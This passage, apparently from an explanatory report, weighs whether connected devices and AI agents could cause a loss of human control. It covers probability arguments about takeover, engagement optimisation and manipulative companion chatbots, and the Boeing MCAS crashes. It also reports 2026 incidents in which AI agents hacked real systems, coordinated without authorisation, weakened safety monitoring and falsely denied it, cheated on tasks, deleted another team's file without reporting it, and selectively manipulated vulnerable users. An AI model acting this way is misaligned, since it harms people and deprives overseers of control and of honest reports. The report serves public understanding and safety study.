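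The AI Futures Project disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a study found that 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys count trivial uses. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. These figures are old, and the two sides are partly measuring different things, since reorganising a hospital takes years longer than trying a chatbot.

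Connected devices spread slowly but can change quickly. A front-door lock may stay in place for fifteen years, so a town will not soon be full of intelligent locks. But once the locks are installed, their maker can change how they all behave with one update. Slow adoption gives people time to make rules for the equipment before they install it, but much less time afterwards. Institutions can also be slow to protect people. For example, 23 European Union countries missed the deadline for the Platform Work Directive.

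One part of the 2025 essay does depend on limits to AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters for devices because a sufficiently persuasive system could get someone to open a lock that it cannot control. AI Futures Project sees no reason why these abilities should be limited to the human level. Forecasting improved greatly once researchers identified unusually good forecasters and combined their judgements, so anyone in 1980 who took the experts of the day as the limit would have been wrong.

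In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position. They said they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks such as hacking. The admission about testing affects a central claim of their 2025 guide, that AI's risks arise when people put it to use, which would leave many chances to intervene. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

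Kapoor and Narayanan say that much else has held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that trouble will arrive gradually enough for people to respond, but the support is weaker than it looks because people mostly hear about the agents that hide badly.

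The account's treatment of self-improvement has also changed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor meant the account to hold even if AI began to improve itself, although they conceded in a footnote to the guide that they would then be more likely to be wrong. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes it better. The AI Futures Project expected recursive self-improvement within two to ten years of 2025. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expected AI capabilities to keep growing rapidly and society to change more slowly, and wanted resilience to become central to defences against AI's risks. In their first tests of self-improvement, expert reviewers rejected the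 research papers that AI agents had written, but such results go out of date within months.

The remaining argument is a good one against a sudden transformation of homes, hospitals and workplaces. It is weaker against the fear that people will hand over control step by step, since that was always expected to take decades. Resistance and regulation can stop that process, but only if people act during that time.

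### Multiplying the premises

The claim that an AI could take control through devices is conjunctive, which means that it fails if any one of its premises fails. The five premises were capability, unintended goals, incentive, reach and persistence. Suppose each has an even chance of being true and none affects the others. The chance that all five are true is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125,

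or about 3 per cent. A story can therefore sound plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. The even chances are illustrations rather than estimates, and so are the other invented figures that follow.

The premises probably do affect one another. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, companies build powerful agents in a hurry, and each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true. In the other, they work slowly and check everything, and each premise has a 20 per cent chance. Averaged over both futures, each premise still has a 50 per cent chance. But the chance that all five are true is half of 0.8⁵ plus half of 0.2⁵, or about 16 per cent, five times the earlier figure. If the premises were always either all true or all false, it would be 50 per cent.

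Dependence between the premises can also support the sceptics. Enslavement needs a sixth premise, that the AI has a use for human labour, and this becomes less likely as the AI becomes more capable. Multiplying the probability that the AI is highly capable by the probability that it has a use for human labour, as if the two were independent, would exaggerate the danger.

The chance of a takeover is higher if there are several routes to the same outcome. An AI might gain reach by using stolen passwords, by using permissions that households grant, or by persuading people to act for it. If each route independently has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. With that value for reach, the chance that all five premises hold rises from about 3 to about 5.5 per cent. Three entirely separate routes to a takeover, each with a 3 per cent chance,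 would give a combined chance of about 9 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is easy to abuse. A sceptic can make almost any event look impossible by dividing it into enough steps and treating them as independent. Ten such steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, multiply to about 0.1 per cent. Joe Carlsmith avoided this by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. In 2021 his six estimates, which ranged from 40 to 95 per cent, multiplied to about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

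Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such numbers. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but nobody has a record of AI takeovers or a precise model of one. AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and governments still prepare for it. It also points to early 2020, when some observers thought a pandemic was unlikely because predicting one required several unproven assumptions about how the new coronavirus would spread. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes believers defend every premise. It cannot show that the danger is negligible, since most people would take precautions against a 3 per cent chance of losing control of their society.

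### Does the fear distract from ordinary faults?

Zador and LeCun argue that the Terminator distracts from likelier dangers such as AI weapons and lost jobs. Sinha (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern. For connected devices, the neglected problems would be weak passwords, makers that stop issuing security updates, and cameras that send recordings of a family to a company's servers. These problems already harm people and require no advance in AI.

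A dramatic fear may plausibly draw public attention away from a dull one, but Zador and LeCun give no evidence that this happens. Concern about one can also support action on the other, because many of the remedies are the same. Since April 2024, Britain has banned the sale of consumer devices that share an easily guessed factory password. The ban was a response to ordinary attacks like Mirai, but it would also close one of the easiest ways for an AI to take over a large number of devices. A manual dial on the wall helps a family whose supplier has gone bankrupt as much as one whose AI agent will not obey. Privacy is a partial exception, since a camera can be secure against intruders and still send everything it records to its maker.

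The complaint is stronger when it concerns blame. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The word suggests that a machine has rebelled, and makes the company that ran it sound like another victim. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with security specialists that OpenAI had not adequately protected its agents, and want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. If an AI agent that ran a family's heating locked them out of the controls, they would need to know which company to sue.

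## Whether devices built to hold attention lead to a loss of control

When people say they are slaves to a device, they usually mean a phone they can't stop checking. The companies behind its apps may fully control their software and earn money every time the owner looks, which is very different from an AI that nobody can switch off. But software that learns to hold attention might also learn to manipulate people, and people who have grown attached to it might not want it corrected.

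### How engagement optimisation works

Engagement optimisation means using software to find out what makes people use a product more, and then doing it. It runs on much the same loop as a connected heating system, with a person's attention in place of the room temperature. A video service on a connected television might work like this:

1. Observe: the app records what the household watches, when it pauses and when it switches off.
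2. Predict: a model estimates how much longer the viewer would stay after each thing the app could do next.
3. Act: the app picks the option with the highest estimate, such as starting the next episode after five seconds. Now and then it tries another option to see what happens.
4. Measure: the app records how long the viewer actually stayed.
5. Update: the company's software adjusts the model to make the next prediction more accurate.

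For a video service designed to maximize viewing time, every extra minute counts as an improvement. The service therefore has no target at which to stop, unlike a thermostat, which stops heating when the room reaches 20 degrees.

Many phone apps are also designed to build a habit. Aylsworth and Castro, in *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist*, describe a cycle from a design guide by Nir Eyal. A notification prompts the user to open the app and scroll. The reward varies, as on a slot machine. Sometimes the user finds a message from a friend and sometimes nothing. The user then adds something, perhaps a photo, and has a reason to come back and see who liked it.

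Aylsworth and Castro argue that such habits threaten autonomy, which they take to include the ability to set and pursue one's own goals. Someone who wants to spend the evening reading but keeps picking up the phone is failing at a goal she set herself. In a 2018 survey they cite, 39 per cent of people, and 60 per cent of those aged 18 to 34, said they used their phone more than they wanted to. People can do something more than they want to and still be able to stop, so these answers do not show that the respondents had lost control.

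The objective itself is easy to write down. If eₜ is the number of minutes a person uses the product on day t, and π is the policy by which the system chooses its actions, the system looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T],

where E means the expected value and T is the number of days the company cares about. The person's wellbeing is not in the formula. It affects the result only if it changes how long the person uses the product.

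Designing a device to hold attention often does little harm, because people tend to use things they like. Suppose that watching television for m minutes in an evening is worth m − m²/120 points to the viewer. During the first hour, each extra minute benefits both the viewer and the company. After that, each extra minute makes the evening worse for the viewer, while the company continues to gain. At 120 minutes, the viewer is no better off than if they had not watched at all.

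Adding wellbeing to the objective helps less than one might expect. If the company gave a minute of viewing and a point of wellbeing equal weight, it would maximise m + (m − m²/120). This total peaks at 120 minutes, when the viewer's benefit has fallen to zero. Even if wellbeing counted ten times as much, the company would do best at 66 minutes.

Companies also have to worry about customers leaving. Suppose people use a chat app for 30 minutes a day and 5 per cent of them delete it each month, so the average user stays for 20 months. Answering every goodbye with a guilt-inducing message raises daily use to 35 minutes but annoys some people. The trick increases total use as long as monthly departures stay below about 5.8 per cent. If leaving is difficult, fewer of the annoyed users will go, and even worse tricks can increase total use. Making it hard to leave therefore weakens the main thing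 that keeps the pursuit of engagement in line with what people want.

### Four tests

Engagement-driven harm and loss of control can both involve a device that keeps going when someone wants it to stop. Four questions help tell them apart: whose aim the behaviour serves, whether the maker could stop it today, whether the system resists correction, and which remedy works. The table applies these questions to a television that starts the next episode by itself, a talking toy that discourages a child from saying goodbye, and an AI agent that restores its own access after its owner switches it off.

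| Test | Television | Toy | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aim does it serve? | The maker's | Usually the maker's | Possibly nobody's |
| Could the maker stop it today? | Yes, with an update | Yes, with new instructions to its language model | Only if it can find and close every route back in |
| Does it resist correction? | No | It pleads with the child but accepts an update | Yes |
| Which remedy works? | Autoplay off by default, time limits | Design rules, or a parent taking the toy away | Cancelling passwords, isolating machines |

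The agent might run a family's heating, for example. If the family revokes the agent's password, it might find another in an old email and log back in because the house is still cold. A fine might make the maker more careful with its next product, but it would not remove the agent from the heating system.

The toy is harder to classify because its maker may not have intended it to plead with a child to stay. A language model learns from human conversation and fiction, in which friends often ask each other to stay, so the toy may do the same without anyone at the company having decided that it should. The maker would still be in control, since it could change the behaviour in an afternoon.

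Whether a company can withdraw a harmful feature is also a separate question from whether it will. If it can but keeps the feature because it is profitable, the problem is the company. This case belongs with those of lenders and platforms that rule people through devices, and the remedy is to change what the company is allowed to do or what it earns from doing it.

### What happens when people say goodbye

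De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps, which offer a chatbot that plays a friend or partner. The researchers used a GPT model to write the user's side of each conversation. After the chatbot had replied four times, they sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded its answer. They collected 200 answers from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people checked them for six kinds of manipulation. Some answers implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye, and a few described the character physically holding the user back.

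PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59 per cent of its answers, Talkie in 57 per cent, Replika in 31 per cent, Character.ai in 26.5 per cent and Chai in 13.5 per cent. The average for these five apps was 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to support mental wellbeing, used none.

The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. People who received a manipulative answer sent up to 14 times as many messages after their goodbye as people who received a neutral one. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so more use within a conversation does not necessarily mean greater wellbeing. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, which a company would miss if it measured only the next ten minutes.

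The conversations were short, and the simulated users had no history with the chatbot. It is unclear from the counts whether any company intended the behaviour. Flourish's result suggests that a maker can avoid it, so the apps belong with the television in this comparison.

All six products are apps, and researchers have tested physical toys much less systematically. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that some AI toys acted dismayed when testers said they had to leave. Its most alarming results concerned what the toys talked about. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, discussed sexual fetishes and explained where to find knives and matches. The report embarrassed FoloToy and OpenAI, which both had the power to stop the bear. FoloToy soon suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the toymaker's access to its models.

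In January 2026 Common Sense Media, an American charity that rates products for families, found that more than a quarter of the replies from the AI toys it tested were unsuitable for children. In March a team at the University of Cambridge reported on 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy with a chatbot inside. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misrecognised the words and gave a cheerful reply suggesting that they keep the fun going. The reply was bad for the child and encouraged a longer conversation, but the most likely cause was poor speech recognition rather than a design meant to hold attention.

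The tests of toys cover a handful of products and do not show how often toys discourage children from saying goodbye, so the results cannot be compared with the figures for apps. A toy might affect a small child more than a chatbot affects an adult, because it has a face and sits on the child's bed, but a parent can also take it away.

### What the American cases established

The best evidence about who controls a product built to hold attention comes from lawsuits over social media. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google to blame for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. After deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days, the jurors decided that the companies had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The award was $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta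 to pay 70 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

A second case in Los Angeles never reached a jury. Snap settled on 2 November, after Alphabet, Meta and TikTok had settled, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. More than 3,000 similar lawsuits are pending in federal court, and an appeals court refused in August to block them.

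In New Mexico's case against Meta, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the psychological harm that the company's platforms cause children to pollution from factories. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he imposed a penalty of $567 million in August, on top of $375 million from a jury in March. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. But he did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations, reasoning that rival platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta's would harm the company. Meta said it would appeal.

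Later that month Meta agreed to settle with nearly all the states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a payment of up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. These users could choose a feed without personalised recommendations, and an independent auditor would check whether Meta complied. Autoplay would remain, but GBH (2026) reports that prompts would show teenagers how to turn it off.

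The settlement also deals with the problem that held the New Mexico judge back, which is that a company acting alone would lose users' time to its rivals. It would lose less if the others acted too. Under the settlement, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours if other platforms accept similar terms. A maker may therefore be able to stop a harmful feature today but still have a strong reason to wait for the others.

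These cases closely fit the tests for engagement-driven harm. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental wellbeing. Meta's lawyers resisted, but the company settled and promised to change the products within months, which it could not have done if the software had escaped its control.

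The remedies were slow, however. Newspapers reported in 2021 that Meta knew about harm to teenagers, the states sued in 2023, and the settlement came in 2026. The remedies may also be too weak, since $17 billion spread evenly over ten years is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The cases also do not establish which features cause the harm. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each feature on its own will be weaker, because the combination matters most.

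All of the defendants ran apps. Children used those apps on phones in their bedrooms, but the plaintiffs blamed the design of the feeds and notifications rather than the phones themselves.

### The European ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems, whether in apps or toys, that rely on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

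The law covers techniques whose "objective, or the effect" is to distort behaviour, so a toy maker could not avoid it simply by arguing that nobody had told the toy to make children feel guilty. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that keeps children interested by rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture.

The requirement of significant harm limits what else the ban covers. A chatbot that keeps an adult talking for another ten minutes probably doesn't violate it, but the same tactic might if used every night on a lonely fourteen-year-old who stops sleeping. A simple autoplay timer may not even count as AI. The ban works by threatening companies and assumes that they can change what their systems do, so it is mostly irrelevant to the agent that logs itself back in.

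### How approval can teach manipulation

So far the evidence supports treating attention and control as separate problems. The best reason to connect them is the way companies train AI models. If a company rewards a model whenever users press a thumbs-up button, the model learns to do whatever gets thumbs-ups, whether or not that is honest help.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this with simulated users and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In one case, a model playing a therapist encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving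 properly with everyone else.

That selectivity makes the behaviour hard to find. An inspector who tested such a model by posing as 30 randomly chosen users would have about a 55 per cent chance of never posing as a vulnerable one (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and filtering out bad examples with other AI models. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

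Simulated users are easier to fool than real ones, and the researchers chose settings in which manipulation would be rewarded. But a milder problem soon appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. It began withdrawing the update within four days. The episode supports Williams and Carroll's account of how the problem arises, and it also shows that the maker could stop it.

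Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that a conversation might distort a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. Claude sometimes confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, passed moral judgement on people it had never heard from, or wrote entire personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

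Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though they were more common when the topic was relationships or lifestyle. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These rates are low, but popular assistants have many conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 77,000 severe cases daily.

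The study measured only the potential for disempowerment, and a conversation in which a chatbot endorses a delusion may do no lasting harm. Conversations with this potential became more common over time, but the reason is unclear. People may have started bringing more personal problems to the assistant, or trusting it more. The most important result for the question of control is that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that trained directly on those ratings would reward the behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues. Claude is an app, and neither this study nor Williams and Carroll's experiment involved a physical device.

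### Could attachment weaken the will to correct a system?

A system that made people stop wanting to correct it would produce much the same result as a loss of control, even though it would not meet the definition. Heavy use could have this effect by making people fond of the system or afraid to be without it. They might also lose skills by relying on it.

OpenAI accidentally came close to testing whether users' attachment to an AI model could keep it from being switched off. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Some users who had come to treat the old model as a friend protested loudly, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests, when by the company's own account only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users had delayed the shutdown by six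 months without the model itself having to resist.

People who think these devices could lead to a loss of control can combine these findings into an argument. Training on approval gives a model an aim its makers did not intend. It may also teach the model which people are easiest to influence, which would help an AI get someone to unlock a door or restore a password. The users most affected also rate the model highly and object when its maker tries to change it. If it could speak to people in every room, such a system would have more chances to influence them than a website has.

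Those who consider attention-holding devices a separate problem from loss of control can point to what happened in each case. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days and eventually retired GPT-4o. Meta's users did not stop the states from suing, and many parents supported the states. Williams and Carroll's models learned to win approval within a conversation, which is very different from planning to stay in operation for years. The remedies also differ. A two-hour limit on Instagram is meant to help a teenager who can't sleep, isolating a server is meant to contain an agent with a stolen password, and neither measure addresses the other problem.

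The disagreement depends largely on what the system can do about people leaving. In the earlier chat app example, the average person used the app for 30 minutes a day and stayed for 20 months. Cutting monthly departures from 5 to 4 per cent would extend the average stay to 25 months and raise total use by a quarter, even if nobody enjoyed the app more. An objective based on total use therefore rewards making it harder to leave as readily as it rewards improving the app.

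A television's recommendation software can do little to act on this incentive because it only chooses videos. A home agent with access to the family's email, bank account and heating can do much more. It might learn to archive subscription renewal reminders, or to let the house get cold whenever someone tries a rival product. This behavior would help the maker keep customers, though the maker might never have asked for it, and would also resist the family's attempts to correct the agent. The four tests would then no longer give the same result.

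The maker could still stop such an agent, so nobody would yet have fully lost control of it. An agent trained to retain customers constantly sees them try to leave and can learn from experience what keeps them, but its maker hardly ever tries to shut it down, so it gets almost no practice at preventing that. To resist its maker, it would have to work out for itself that a shutdown by the company also ends the household's use, as Omohundro's chess robot works out that being switched off would end its games. A more capable agent is more likely to manage this.

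Devices built to hold attention could therefore lead to a loss of control, but only if an agent can plan, is rewarded for keeping customers, and has access to the tools customers use to leave. Makers could prevent much of this by not rewarding home agents for retention and by denying them access to cancellation and the heating's manual controls. A company that depends on subscriptions may not want to do either, in which case the company would again be the first thing to correct.

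## How deployed devices and AI agents behave

Amazon and Google already let language models control devices in millions of homes, though the home agent that hides renewal reminders to keep a family subscribed is hypothetical. In 2026, AI companies and outside testers published a good deal about what AI agents do when they have passwords, tools and an internet connection. These records are the best available evidence on whether such systems tend to gain or keep power over people.

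### What home assistants can operate

Google began replacing its older assistant on home speakers with Gemini for Home in October 2025, and Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Both can operate lights, thermostats, plugs, cameras, robot vacuum cleaners and many door locks once the resident has linked them to the account. Residents can also describe a routine in ordinary speech, such as turning on the hall light when the front door opens after dark, and the assistant turns it into a rule. Gemini for Home summarises what the cameras recorded during the day, and Alexa+ can order groceries or book a taxi.

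Reviewers have mostly complained that these assistants are unreliable. Jennifer Pattison Tuohy wrote in The Verge in December 2025 that Alexa+ often failed to start her coffee machine and gave a different excuse almost every time. Older assistants matched a phrase to a stored command, whereas a language model composes a new response to each request, so the same words can work one time and fail the next.

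### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers test such models in simulated homes. In *HomeBench* (2025), the prompt lists the state of every device in a virtual home and the commands each one accepts. Some instructions are valid and others are impossible to carry out. GPT-4o succeeded on none of the invalid instructions that involved several devices. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) uses the same test on models that researchers have shrunk. Its prompt includes an instruction to return an error if a device or setting does not exist.

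*SMH-Bench* is harder. Some of its 1,100 tasks are set in a simulated home with 31 rooms and 135 devices. A command counts as a success only if the right devices end up in the right state and the others stay unchanged. The table gives percentage success rates for the model with the highest average and for a small model, each in the better of its two test settings.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
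|---|---|---|
| Simple commands | 94.0 | 69.3 |
| Commands for several devices | 84.4 | 45.6 |
| Vague requests | 92.0 | 72.0 |
| Automation rules | 64.0 | 21.3 |
| Conversations over several turns | 88.5 | 65.0 |
| Remembered preferences | 86.0 | 57.0 |
| Questions about the home | 88.0 | 76.0 |
| Average | 85.2 | 56.5 |

If 94 per cent of simple commands succeed, a family that gives twenty a day would see about one fail. Mistakes in automation rules are more common and more troublesome, because a faulty rule keeps running until somebody finds it. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

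These benchmarks measure competence. The simulator in *SMH-Bench* rejects any command that a device does not support, and the tasks give a model no way to extend its access or prevent its removal. A model's score, whether perfect or poor, is therefore no evidence of whether it would seek power if it could.

### Four kinds of failure at home

The most common failures in these tests are misunderstandings. For example, a resident says that the dining room feels like a steamer, and the model has to work out whether to cool the room, dry the air or ask what the resident wants. If it picks the wrong room, the resident is annoyed and repeats the request.

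A model can also invent a device or an event. An invented device is usually harmless because there is nothing to carry out the command. An invented event can do more damage because the software may have nothing to check it against. When Ryan Whitwam reviewed Gemini for Home for Ars Technica in 2025, he received a summary that reported a deer in the family room, but the animal was a dog. If the household had linked the summaries to an alarm or a lock, the mistake would have had physical consequences.

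Conflicting rules can cause trouble even if every part works. Suppose one rule unlocks the front door when the smoke alarm sounds, and another locks any unlocked door after eleven at night. If a fire starts at ten past eleven, the door unlocks and then locks again a minute later, which could trap the residents even though nobody intended it. A home with 40 rules has 780 pairs that might conflict, and few people will check them all.

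Outsiders can also hijack an assistant. Researchers showed in 2025 that instructions hidden in material from an outsider could make Gemini operate shutters and a boiler, and Google added protections. This is the only one of the four kinds of failure in which a person, or anything else, is trying to control the home.

### The automatic system that overrode its pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software is the best-documented example of an automatic system overriding the people who were trying to stop it, although the software contained no AI and the plane was not a connected device.

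The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when it was already high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). A small vane on the side of the nose measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

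Each command could last about nine seconds. The pilots could reverse it with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS repeated the command if the reading was still too high, with no limit on the number of repeats. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic movements of the stabiliser on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. Boeing had also left the system out of the pilots' manual.

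On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. More than twenty times, the aircraft's automatic MCAS software pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up. He then handed over to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The previous evening, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely.

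Boeing then reminded airlines of the procedure for cutting the power, and American regulators let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The pilots cut the power, as Boeing had advised, but at that speed the force of the air on the tail was too great for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people.

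Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The United States allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both vanes, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

MCAS had no goal that included beating the pilots, and its rule took no account of why the nose kept rising, although the flight recordings look like a struggle between two wills. Repeated resistance is therefore poor evidence of a motive. The case also weakens the idea that an off switch is a sufficient safeguard, because the Ethiopian crew used theirs and still crashed. A connected heating system or lock could fail in the same way if it relied on one sensor, repeated its commands without limit and gave residents no practical way to override it.

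### What AI agents did in 2026

An AI agent with a web browser and a few passwords has many more options than MCAS or a home assistant, and people can increasingly connect such agents to devices. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. After the Hugging Face break-in, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

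In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. In October OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI said publicly that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

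Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data restricted by a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Fortune reported that in one case a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and the police's system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world effects.

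Four earlier incidents were more serious. The models were doing hacking exercises against a fictional target and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one exercise, which Anthropic described in September, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. During the exercise, it also looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

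The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found similar behaviour when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to Scientific American, some agents in AISI's tests sent malicious files to real people, and some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. An OpenAI model also went beyond its limits in one run. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so the figures do not show how often a customer's agent would behave like this.

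### How often agents cheat

Incidents show what agents can do but not how often they do it, because nobody counts the uneventful tasks in the same way. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, comes closer to measuring a rate. It puts 20 models through 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent tasked with freeing up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

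OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, the highest rate. If a home agent performed twenty tasks a day and every task offered the same opportunities to cheat, Astra would cheat about once every six days and Flash twelve or thirteen times a day. Most household tasks probably offer fewer.

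Cheating rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent among Google's models alone, so the rate is not fixed for capable agents, and developers can probably reduce it a great deal. But the problem is widespread. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

Gray Swan classifies its cheating benchmark under loss of control. This stretches the term, since the owner of an agent that has deleted the wrong file can still switch it off. Cheating would be more relevant to control if it led to more serious misbehaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the benchmark, mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in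 more serious ways.

### Over-persistence or power-seeking?

The incidents have two rival explanations. One is that the agents were over-persistent, trying so hard to complete an assigned task that they ignored limits any sensible employee would have respected. The other is that they showed early signs of power-seeking, a tendency to gain more access and avoid more oversight than the task requires.

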